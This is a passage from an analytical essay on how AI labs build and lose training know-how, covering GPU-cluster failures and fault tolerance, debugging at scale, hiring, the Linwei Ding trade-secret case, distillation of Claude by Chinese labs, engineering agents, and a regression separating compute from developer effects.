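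Other companies reached similar results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 hidden ones across the company's clusters in three months, and reports up to 97 per cent effective training time on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent by tracking down recurring faults. They also learned to leave out any machine that had failed before, because such machines tend to fail again even after repair. Anyone can now copy that rule, but the operators needed a history of breakdowns to find it.

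Smaller clusters fail at similar rates per GPU. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) is the best public source on much larger clusters. It reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, and gives an expected rate of one failure every 18 minutes on a 100,000-GPU cluster. The last column of the table is total GPU time divided by the number of interruptions, assuming eight GPUs per server.

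| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | about 51,000 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 3.2 days | about 39,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | about 83,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, largest cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | about 30,000 |

Each team counts failures differently, so the comparison is rough, but Meta's hardware seems to have become more reliable per GPU after Llama 3 and then much less reliable at 100,000 GPUs. A cluster that size spans several buildings and needs far more network equipment. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if each network link lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job would probably lose a link within half an hour.

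Restarting also takes longer on a bigger cluster. Meta's engineers kept spare GPUs ready and rewrote parts of the software, but a restart with nearly 100,000 GPUs still took up to ten minutes. Connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Losing ten minutes out of every 18 leaves 44 per cent of the time for training.

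Salpekar and colleagues therefore stopped requiring every GPU to train in lockstep. They divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model and training on its own share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with slightly less data per step. To rejoin, the stopped group copies the current state of the model from healthy GPUs during one step, while the rest keep training. At the end of that step it contributes a correction of zero and receives the total from the other groups, so its model matches theirs. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80 per cent. At $2 per GPU-hour, the improvement is worth about $1.7 million a day.

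The idea can be explained in a paragraph, and earlier researchers had already tried versions of it. Making it work required a new program for exchanging corrections, because Nvidia's standard library is designed for a fixed set of GPUs. Meta tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated. Its engineers write that they could not afford to repeat their measurements at full size to average out the noise, so even a company with 100,000 GPUs gets few chances to practise at that scale.

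### Faults that raise no alarm

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), it caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated one such event every week or two during Gemini training. Heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests would miss.

Numerical errors and silent corruption are a small share of faults but take up a much larger share of engineers' time. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, they caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a single expert, out of 2 trillion parameters in the model, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held that expert and tested it. They later wrote a tool that switches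 off every source of randomness, runs the same short piece of training on each server, and compares the results to identify suspect servers.

Slow machines are another hidden problem. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, or more than 200 steps at 20 seconds a step. Since every GPU waits for the slowest, all of them look slow. Salpekar and colleagues look for the GPU that spends the least time in the shared operations, because the last one to arrive doesn't have to wait for the others. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that hung training jobs, their diagnostic software identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. Checking for the GPU with the least time, like Collins's advice about the laser's wiring, is easy to pass on once somebody thinks to mention it.

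### GPT-4.5 and the small team that could rebuild GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. In April it published a recorded discussion in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned three of the people who had trained the model. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, has collected excerpts. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the system it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster was large enough, so the run had to span several. The team did several very large trial runs first, but the real run still started badly. At one point it was expected to take something like two more years, and the estimate became realistic only as engineers fixed problems during training.

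Much of their work was deciding what to worry about. The team built tools to tell a broken chip from a mistake in the training method or the code. About half the time, a chart that looked alarming turned out to be harmless. One crash happened only once in hundreds or thousands of steps, which made it "something very easy to dismiss", in the words of the discussion, but the team kept looking for the cause.

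According to TIMEWELL, a company that summarised the discussion, the bug was in torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding up a list of numbers. OpenAI had written its own code for most GPU operations and used PyTorch's standard versions only in a few unimportant cases. One rarely used path in torch.sum read the wrong part of memory when the data had a particular pattern. The engineers had first suspected their own, more complicated code and considered a PyTorch bug the least likely explanation. An engineer who knew the answer could have passed it on in one line, but it is of little use once the bug is fixed. The habit of chasing rare errors and the tools for doing so remain valuable.

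Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pre-training, said that retraining GPT-4 would now probably take only five to ten people. Part of his reasoning, Okemwa reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, was that OpenAI had built GPT-4o, a model of similar ability, using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 programme, and that run needed far fewer people. The researcher Daniel Selsam added that knowing something is possible is "a huge cheat code".

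Selsam's remark fits the evidence from lasers and from o1, but knowing that something is possible probably explains little of Paino's estimate. His five to ten people would be OpenAI employees with the company's code, data, clusters and records of past mistakes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so in under three years it had turned the work of a very large team into software that a handful of its own staff could run. Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how long outsiders needed. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 86.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the same as OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Olmo 3 appeared a little over three years after GPT-4 finished training, and *Olmo 3* lists 30 core contributors. The comparison favours Olmo 3, because it reasons before it answers, learned partly from newer OpenAI models, and was trained after MMLU had been on the web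 for years. GPT-4 also covers far more than one exam can measure.

Old mistakes also become public, though not always accurately. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *notes on pretraining parallelisms* repeat a rumour that GPT-4's original training run in 2022 was slow at first because its GPUs summed gradients in FP16, which can cause large rounding errors. For example, adding 10,000 ones in FP16, one at a time, gives 2,048. DeepSeek later avoided this kind of error by summing in 32 bits.

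Know-how about last year's scale therefore goes out of date quickly, but each larger run produces new problems. Tootoonchian said GPT-4.5 had been at the edge of what OpenAI could keep up with on its old system, and that the next tenfold increase would need fault tolerance built in. In the equation for a lead, this knowledge adds more to the leader's pace than to its one-off head start. A lab keeps the benefit only if it keeps training larger models than its rivals, or training them sooner.

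### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which officials had encouraged it to use instead of Nvidia's. The problems included unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weaker software. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they still could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for serving. According to the same report, slow data labelling also delayed the model.

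If the report is right, the team that trained V3 on restricted Nvidia chips could not do the same on another maker's chips, even with that maker's engineers helping on site. The know-how may be very specific to the hardware, or the chips may not have been good enough, in which case no amount of know-how would have helped. Huawei gave some reason to doubt the second explanation in May 2025, when it reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. But that is Huawei's claim about its own product, and the engineers who designed the chips were well placed to use them.

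The later work with V4 on Huawei chips does not settle the question because it did not include pre-training a flagship model from scratch, the task that reportedly failed. The episode is still one of the better examples of know-how that is hard to transfer, but the evidence for it is thin.

### Writing the craft down

Public guides now cover much of what engineers once learned only on the job. In October 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published the Smol Training Playbook, which runs to some 200 pages. It explains how a small team trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs. It also describes failures, such as a first attempt at the main run, which the team abandoned because a bug gave slices of the model on different GPUs the same random starting values. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a lecture for users of the laboratory's supercomputer,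 calls data preparation "the first wall" and treats it as an engineering problem to solve before the first GPU starts. It comes with code for launching runs, training models and blending data. Newcomers can also use Olmo 3's data, code and training logs, and the libraries DeepSeek released for mixture-of-experts models, so they have far more to start from than the laser builders Collins studied.

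These guides are best at recording what journal articles conveyed badly about the laser, such as dead ends, odd settings and which causes to suspect first. But people rarely write guides to runs they cannot afford, so there is less detailed guidance for larger runs. The Playbook covers training on hundreds of GPUs and Olmo 3 on about a thousand, and neither describes a mixture-of-experts model. Above 10,000 GPUs, most public accounts are papers by large companies about systems that worked, and readers without such a cluster cannot practise what they describe.

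The quick progress of new labs doesn't show that this sort of know-how is unimportant, though some observers once cited Anthropic and EleutherAI to argue that it hardly mattered. Anthropic, founded in 2021, rebuilt the infrastructure for training large models in less than a year, but its founders had already built GPT-3 at OpenAI. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers with little money, had trained a model with 20 billion parameters by early 2022, against 540 billion for PaLM, which Google announced that spring. EleutherAI's success is good evidence that a determined group could learn the basics without experienced staff, but it never reached the frontier. xAI, which later reached much larger scale, announced itself in July 2023, had a cluster of 100,000 GPUs running in 2024 and released Grok 3, a model close to the best of its time, in February 2025. That took 19 months and a great deal of money.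 Its founding team came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading groups, so its speed, like Anthropic's, is weak evidence of how long people without that experience would need.

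## How know-how moves from one lab to another

Anthropic and xAI started with people who had learned the work at other labs. Hiring is the most visible way for knowledge to leave a lab. Knowledge also leaves when researchers talk to friends at rival companies, when a few employees steal files, and when labs train their own models on the answers of a competitor's model. A lab can now also buy engineering work from an AI agent, a model that writes code, runs it and corrects it with little supervision. These routes carry different things, and blocking one may not slow the others.

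### Conversation

An AI safety researcher who works outside the labs, but often talks to their staff, has tried to estimate how much insiders know that he doesn't. He compared learning everything an employee of one AI company can see today with learning everything that well-connected outsiders, who also hear the rumours, will know some months from now. He would value the two equally if the outsiders' knowledge came from about 2.5 months in the future. The median view among the AI company employees he informally polled was similar, and he would like someone to run a proper survey.

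He bases his figure on a review of what insiders know. He thinks their biggest advantage is in safety work, such as how a company trains a model's character, because little of it is public. They have a smaller advantage in knowing what new models can do, since companies now release most models soon after testing them. He ranks algorithms and model design last. Open models are not far behind closed ones despite having less computing power, so he doubts that the closed labs are hiding much.

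He does name exceptions. One was DeepMind's finding, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. Another was OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning for chains of thought. That project, called Q*, existed by November 2023, but OpenAI didn't show o1 until September 2024. The best-known recipe of recent years therefore stayed inside one company for at least ten months, four times his average.

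His estimate is less useful for judging what a rival lab would gain, because he was asking what would help him make AI safer, while a competitor wants data mixes, training settings and the programs that keep a cluster running. He gives data mixes little weight, but Liang reportedly told investors that much of the remaining difference between labs lies in data. The researcher also concedes that open models have probably learned from the outputs of closed ones, so their scores make their developers' methods look better than they are. Others reply that open models are close to closed ones mainly in coding and similar tasks, where their developers concentrate, and are further behind elsewhere.

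If an outsider does no research and learns everything from releases and gossip, the equation for a lead implies that the gap settles at 1/c, where c is the monthly copying rate. A gap of 2.5 months would then mean a copying rate of roughly 40 per cent a month and a half-life of about seven weeks. At the 10.6 per cent in Gan's model, the same outsider would be more than nine months behind. The 2.5-month figure measures the spread of information and Gan's measures the spread of capability, but information should spread faster.

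Talk is most useful for learning which of several half-promising ideas to take seriously. Epoch AI reports an unconfirmed story, heard by word of mouth, that Anthropic had reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. Epoch finds the story believable. Anthropic released its first public reasoning model in February 2025, more than five months after o1. If the story is true, Anthropic took about two weeks to reproduce the recipe and spent the rest of the time turning it into a product or working on other priorities.

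Epoch points out that even if a lab learned all of a closed model's innovations on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own model, which might take three months while the leader moved on. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so whatever they learn from others, they still need to experiment. Having a lab's internal results is less useful than being able to run the next experiment or question the person who ran the last one. Collins's laser builders likewise got less help from people who had read all about the laser but never built one.

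Researchers at the richest labs also read their rivals' papers and download their models, so Epoch doubts that the spread of ideas favours followers by much. It cites an economic study in which a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms with similar technology was associated with a 2 to 3 per cent rise in a company's own market value. Epoch does not think benefits of this size could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

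### Hiring

Engineers who change jobs bring habits and memories of what failed, which they rarely mention in conversation. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can leave one lab and start at another the following week. Trade-secret law still forbids taking documents or revealing secrets. But an engineer who spent four months on an approach that failed can steer a new employer away from it without revealing anything specific.

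Higher pay draws researchers, and their know-how, to the leading labs. Epoch AI puts the pay of early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. That is still about twice as much after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. People also take know-how the other way, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

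Meta has run the most expensive test of Amodei's claim that a group holds engineering know-how collectively. In June 2025, after developers responded coolly to Llama 4, it agreed to invest $14.3 billion for about half the shares of Scale AI, a company that organises people to write and check training data. The deal brought Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and his most senior engineers to Meta, where Wang became chief AI officer, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. Meta also hired researchers from rival labs with pay in the millions, and Wang built a small, secretive group called TBD Lab.

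The group's first large model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, ten months after the deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presents it as the first of a new family of models. Wang wrote that the work began nine months earlier with a rebuild of the company's whole AI system, including its infrastructure, model architecture and data pipelines. His account is reported in Business Novinite's *Meta разработи първия си AI модел за 14 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Business Insider.

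Wang conceded that Muse Spark trailed its rivals in coding. Mint relays a Financial Times report that Meta employees who tried it for software work still preferred Anthropic's Claude. Some insiders said the model relied on code and data from Llama 4, although Wang had described it as built from scratch. Others compared parts of it with DeepSeek's latest model. If that resemblance is real, some of the know-how that seems to have come from hiring may have come from DeepSeek's papers.

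*Alexandr Wang dẫn dắt Meta phát triển AI*, a Vietnamese article from Soha on Wang's first year, reports differing opinions of the new team. Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor and former vice-president of AI research at Meta, was impressed by how much TBD Lab had done in so short a time. A former Meta employee said its leaders had set a fairly low bar for Muse Spark while other labs were moving very fast. In September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). That would be 15 months after the deal, but it is Meta's assessment of its own product.

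Meta's newly hired engineers took ten months to produce a model that was still behind. That is longer than one or two training runs should take, which suggests that they did not bring all the know-how they needed with them. But they evidently brought something the company's previous organisation lacked, since it had failed with Behemoth despite years of experience and plenty of chips. Wang's list of what they rebuilt may explain the delay. Engineers cannot bring a former employer's cluster software or data pipelines to a new job, so they have to write them again with colleagues who learned different habits elsewhere.

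The test is flawed because Meta changed everything at once. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes a bet of more than $100 billion. With that much spending, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the new people and how much from their budget. Meta also never hired an intact team that had trained a frontier model together. Scale's people had worked with one another, but Scale's business was data, and the researchers came from several labs.

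Companies founded by people who left leading labs, such as Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, come closer to testing whether know-how moves with a team. Mistral's three founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, where two of them helped write the original Llama paper. They started the company in spring 2023 and released a model with 7 billion parameters that September and a small mixture-of-experts model in December.

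Mistral's start suggests that three experienced people can bring enough know-how to a new lab to train a good small model within half a year. xAI needed 19 months and far more computing power than Mistral had to get close to the frontier. None of these cases shows how much of the value came from a team's experience of working together and how much from its individual members. Anthropic's team, for example, was the most used to working together, but it also included the people who had trained the largest model of its day. Companies that hired well and still failed are also easy to overlook.

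OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about a year and a half after Anthropic's founders left. Their departure gave a competitor the ability to train such models, but OpenAI kept it too. Either enough of the knowledge was in code and documents, or the remaining staff knew enough between them. So when one team leaves, a lab loses its exclusive hold on the know-how more than its ability to train models.

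A young company with few staff is more exposed. In August 2026 Meta hired Luke Metz, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Former OpenAI staff had started the company the year before. If a lab's main asset is its team, as Liang says of DeepSeek, rivals can try to acquire that asset by hiring team members one at a time.

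### Stolen documents

A thief can copy only what somebody has written down. The clearest public example is Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

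On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which made up half of that verdict, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling.

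The stolen pages described Google's machinery for training large models, including its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its GPU systems. They also covered a custom network card, the software that lets chips exchange data, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. DeepSeek needed the same sort of knowledge for V3, and Meta needed it for its 100,000-GPU runs. Google had written much of it down because thousands of engineers cannot all learn a system by sitting next to the people who designed it. Those documents also make it possible to take the knowledge to another company.

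Ding's pitch rested on his own experience as well as on Google's designs. The Justice Department reports that he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A document from Zhisuan, the company he founded in Shanghai, cited its experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports the US State Department as saying that he also played up his knowledge of Google's technology when he applied to the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus.

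Nothing that came out at the trial suggests that Zhisuan built a working copy. According to The Straits Times, it developed something much smaller, a software platform to help train AI models. Ding had little time, since he resigned from Google in December 2023 and prosecutors charged him the following March. Much of the material also concerned chips that Google designs for its own data centres and that a Shanghai start-up would have struggled to obtain. The pages on GPU systems would have been easier to use elsewhere.

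The ex-Google engineer's case is weak evidence that stolen documents are useless. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A state that stole the same files could give them to experienced engineers with a large budget. Shawn Wang's view that hackers with GPT-4's parameters and OpenAI's emails would still lack much of what they needed remains plausible for a small company, but it has not been tested against a thief with those resources.

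Court cases also misrepresent what thieves take, because copying 2,000 pages leaves evidence for a jury, while an employee who memorises a training setting and mentions it at a new job leaves almost none. Prosecutions will therefore mostly involve bulky engineering material, even if short recipes leak more often. Governments can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related firms, and MiraclePlus, which it said had funded Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies having invested. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

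### Distillation

Distillation requires only the answers of another lab's model, not access to its people or files. By training on those answers, a weaker lab gets some of the abilities that the stronger lab may have needed years of data work and reinforcement learning to produce. Nobody has to put the stronger lab's tacit know-how into words, because the weaker lab can gain these abilities without learning how they were produced.

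In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude on a large scale, in breach of Anthropic's terms. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

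| Lab | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use | 130 billion |

For comparison, Epoch estimates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. By that standard, MiniMax collected enough to improve a model a lot, and Lambert thinks that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. DeepSeek collected less than half as many tokens from Claude as it used for its own small models, so distillation from Claude on this scale cannot explain much of its progress. The data may have been more useful than its size suggests, because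 some of the requests had Claude grade answers. DeepSeek lacked a good automatic grader for writing and other tasks without a checkable answer.

Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from technical records, and that some of the Moonshot traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. It published a summary but not the records, so outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that the labs' quick progress is weaker evidence against those restrictions than it seems, since much of it came from American models. The White House has made a similar accusation about China and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

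Labs may also copy each other in more than one direction. Epoch describes attempts to infer which models were trained on other models' outputs from the words and phrases they tend to use. One interpretation is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have been trained on data from DeepSeek's, but is unsure how much weight any of this deserves.

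Epoch estimated how much less computing power or data a distilled model needs to match an ordinary one, and the results varied widely by test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, this reduced the pre-training needed by more than a hundredfold on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only severalfold on graduate-level science questions. Broader comparisons suggest that the smaller figure is more typical. Olmo 3, whose training data included other models' answers, beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the tokens. Epoch treats that as an upper limit on the effect of distillation, which was only part of the method. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred the full model only about 56 per cent of the time.

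Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold, but probably not close it. At Amodei's figure of a fourfold fall in costs each year, a tenfold disadvantage equals about 20 months of falling costs. If distillation cuts the disadvantage to two and a half times, a follower is about eight months behind. The saving of a year is large, but it depends on distillation narrowing the gap fourfold, which Epoch's evidence supports only loosely.

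How much a distilled model can learn from the original depends partly on its size. R1 scores 97.3 per cent on the mathematics problems and 71.5 per cent on the science questions. The distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science, less than half of R1's score. Epoch also warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on other tasks, especially those that need broad knowledge. A follower still has to build its own reinforcement learning environments.

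A leader can also stop selling its best model, or sell it only to customers it trusts. Anthropic reports that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Followers can thus start distilling a model almost as soon as it goes on sale, but they cannot use distillation to copy anything a leader uses only internally.

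### AI agents that do engineering

Labs might be able to buy some engineering know-how in the form of AI agents. A model trained on public code, manuals and papers can set up a training library, look for the cause of a crash or compare two data filters. A lab that is behind would otherwise have to hire someone who had done this before. Agents also make the published guides and DeepSeek's released code more useful, because they can read all of it and adapt it to a particular cluster.

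Meta again offers a small piece of evidence. After it spent $14.3 billion, partly to acquire engineers, some of its employees preferred to do software work with a competitor's model. That model gave them access to a rival's engineering skill, which was better than what Meta had produced. The account comes from unnamed employees in a press report. It also concerns ordinary software work, so it doesn't show that an agent could have fixed the problems that sank Behemoth.

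Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic says all three accused labs got around this restriction, and that Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted coding and tool use, the abilities an engineering agent needs. If the accusation is right, the two labs were trying to give their own models the skills of a good engineer, which would be worth more to them than any single document.

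An AI agent that a lab buys comes without the internal records of the lab's rivals, such as OpenAI's on the GPT-4.5 run or Google's on its chips, except for the parts that became public. A leading lab can give its own agents such records, along with its code and thousands of past experiments to learn from, and can use models it has not released. Epoch AI adds that frontier companies can afford to run more copies of the best models on their own research. In April 2026 it judged the gains so far to be perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Leaders could then pull further ahead even if the gap in computing power did not grow.

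The equation for a lead shows where these two readings differ. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the follower does 0.8 months of research for every month the leader does. The last column is the settled gap divided by the leader's pace, which is how many calendar months the follower is behind.

| Case | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Copying rate per month | Gap, months of progress | Lead, calendar months |
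|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5% | 4 | 4 |
| Same speed-up for both | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5% | 6 | 4 |
| Same speed-up, easier copying | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| Leader has better agents | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5% | 16 | 8 |
| Leader has better agents, easier copying | 2.0 | 1.2 | 10% | 8 | 4 |

If agents speed up the leading lab and its followers equally, the lead in calendar time stays the same, although the gap in capability grows. Agents shrink the lead only if they make copying easier, and better agents at the leading lab can cancel that benefit entirely. How much agents speed up copying is therefore as important as how much they speed up research. A lab could measure the effect on copying by timing two small teams as they rebuild the same published training system, one with agents and one without.

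Agents could also write down some of a lab's tacit know-how by reading every log, chat message and failed run and producing the notes that engineers never got round to. The lab would depend less on particular people and could train newcomers faster. But its network would also hold more documents of the kind that Ding took from Google, and a thief or departing employee could use them to learn what the team knew without spending years on the team.

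## How much of a lead comes from know-how rather than compute

A lab can be ahead because it knows more than its rivals or because it has more chips, and outsiders, who see only the finished model, can't easily tell which. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most systematic attempt so far to separate the two in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They gathered test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated the compute (number of operations) used to train each one, and calculated how much of the difference in scores compute could explain.

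### One equation for 809 models

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with a correction for lucky guesses. If y is a model's score as a fraction of 1, the equation is

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of the score, which stretches both ends of the scale, where points are hardest to gain. Compute is estimated with the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The period effect is the progress that all developers share, and it has one value for each of three periods. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, with one value for each of ten companies and three groups of smaller developers. The model effect is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

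Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 30 per cent to about 49, and another tenfold increase would take it to about 68. We can use the same figure to express every other effect as a multiple of compute. Models from the last period score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with equal compute. Ten to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5, so a lab in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute for the same result.

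Across the whole sample, compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in scores, developer effects for 14, shared progress for about 7, and model effects for the remaining 47. In some subsets the developer share reaches 34 per cent. Compute matters much more at the frontier. The table breaks down two changes in log-odds. The first is the rise from the best model of the first period to the best of the last, and the second is the move from an early model that scored just above 15 per cent to the smallest later model that did.

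| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain. The model effect is negative because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that compute accounts for 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80 to 90 per cent. These percentages depend on the starting point chosen for measuring compute, because a logarithm has no natural zero, so the changes in the table are better evidence.

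The study relies on outside estimates of training compute for closed models, and its estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably several times too high. That estimate is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, some 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, this would have kept 100,000 GPUs busy for two and a half years. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the increase, so the conclusion would still hold.

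However, the conclusion is about how the frontier moved over a year and a half, while a lead is a difference between rivals at one moment. If two labs have equal clusters, compute explains none of the gap between them, no matter how much of the field's growth it explains. The study's separate regression on 61 of the larger models from major companies is more relevant. The difference between its effects for OpenAI and DeepSeek implies that OpenAI used compute about four times as efficiently, but this figure is very rough because the standard error of OpenAI's effect is larger than that difference.

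### What a developer effect contains

The companies with the largest developer effects are not the ones with the best models. Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, Nvidia gets slightly more than that, and DeepSeek gets only 2.3 times as much. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The compute recorded for Minitron is enough for only about 100 billion tokens, so it evidently leaves out the training of the larger model. Microsoft's small Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions them as a good example of how much such data can save. Some of the developer effect is therefore distillation, or compute that somebody used earlier and the formula does not count.

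The estimates for the leading labs are imprecise. OpenAI's effect corresponds to a factor of about 10, but the range within one standard error runs from 1.4 to 79. Models from the same developer also differ widely. Among the main developers, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period. Either a company's know-how does not apply equally to everything it trains, or the company had different aims for different models. In addition, 770 of the entries derive from only 211 base models.

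A fixed developer effect cannot capture a temporary lead either. It assigns each company a single value for the whole two and a half years, so a secret that put a lab ahead for six months would mostly be counted in the model effects. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this.

The equation counts some know-how as compute. Meta's engineers raised the productive time of a 98,000-GPU cluster from about 44 to 80 per cent and so got 1.8 times as many operations from the same chips. The equation would count the extra operations as additional scale. It would do the same with the gain from DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations an hour without changing how many the model needs.

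A rival could buy some of the other advantages that are counted as know-how. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, according to Epoch, and a company that pays experts to write training examples will look more efficient than one that doesn't. The developer effect could therefore overstate or understate what a lab knows, and these data aren't enough to tell which.

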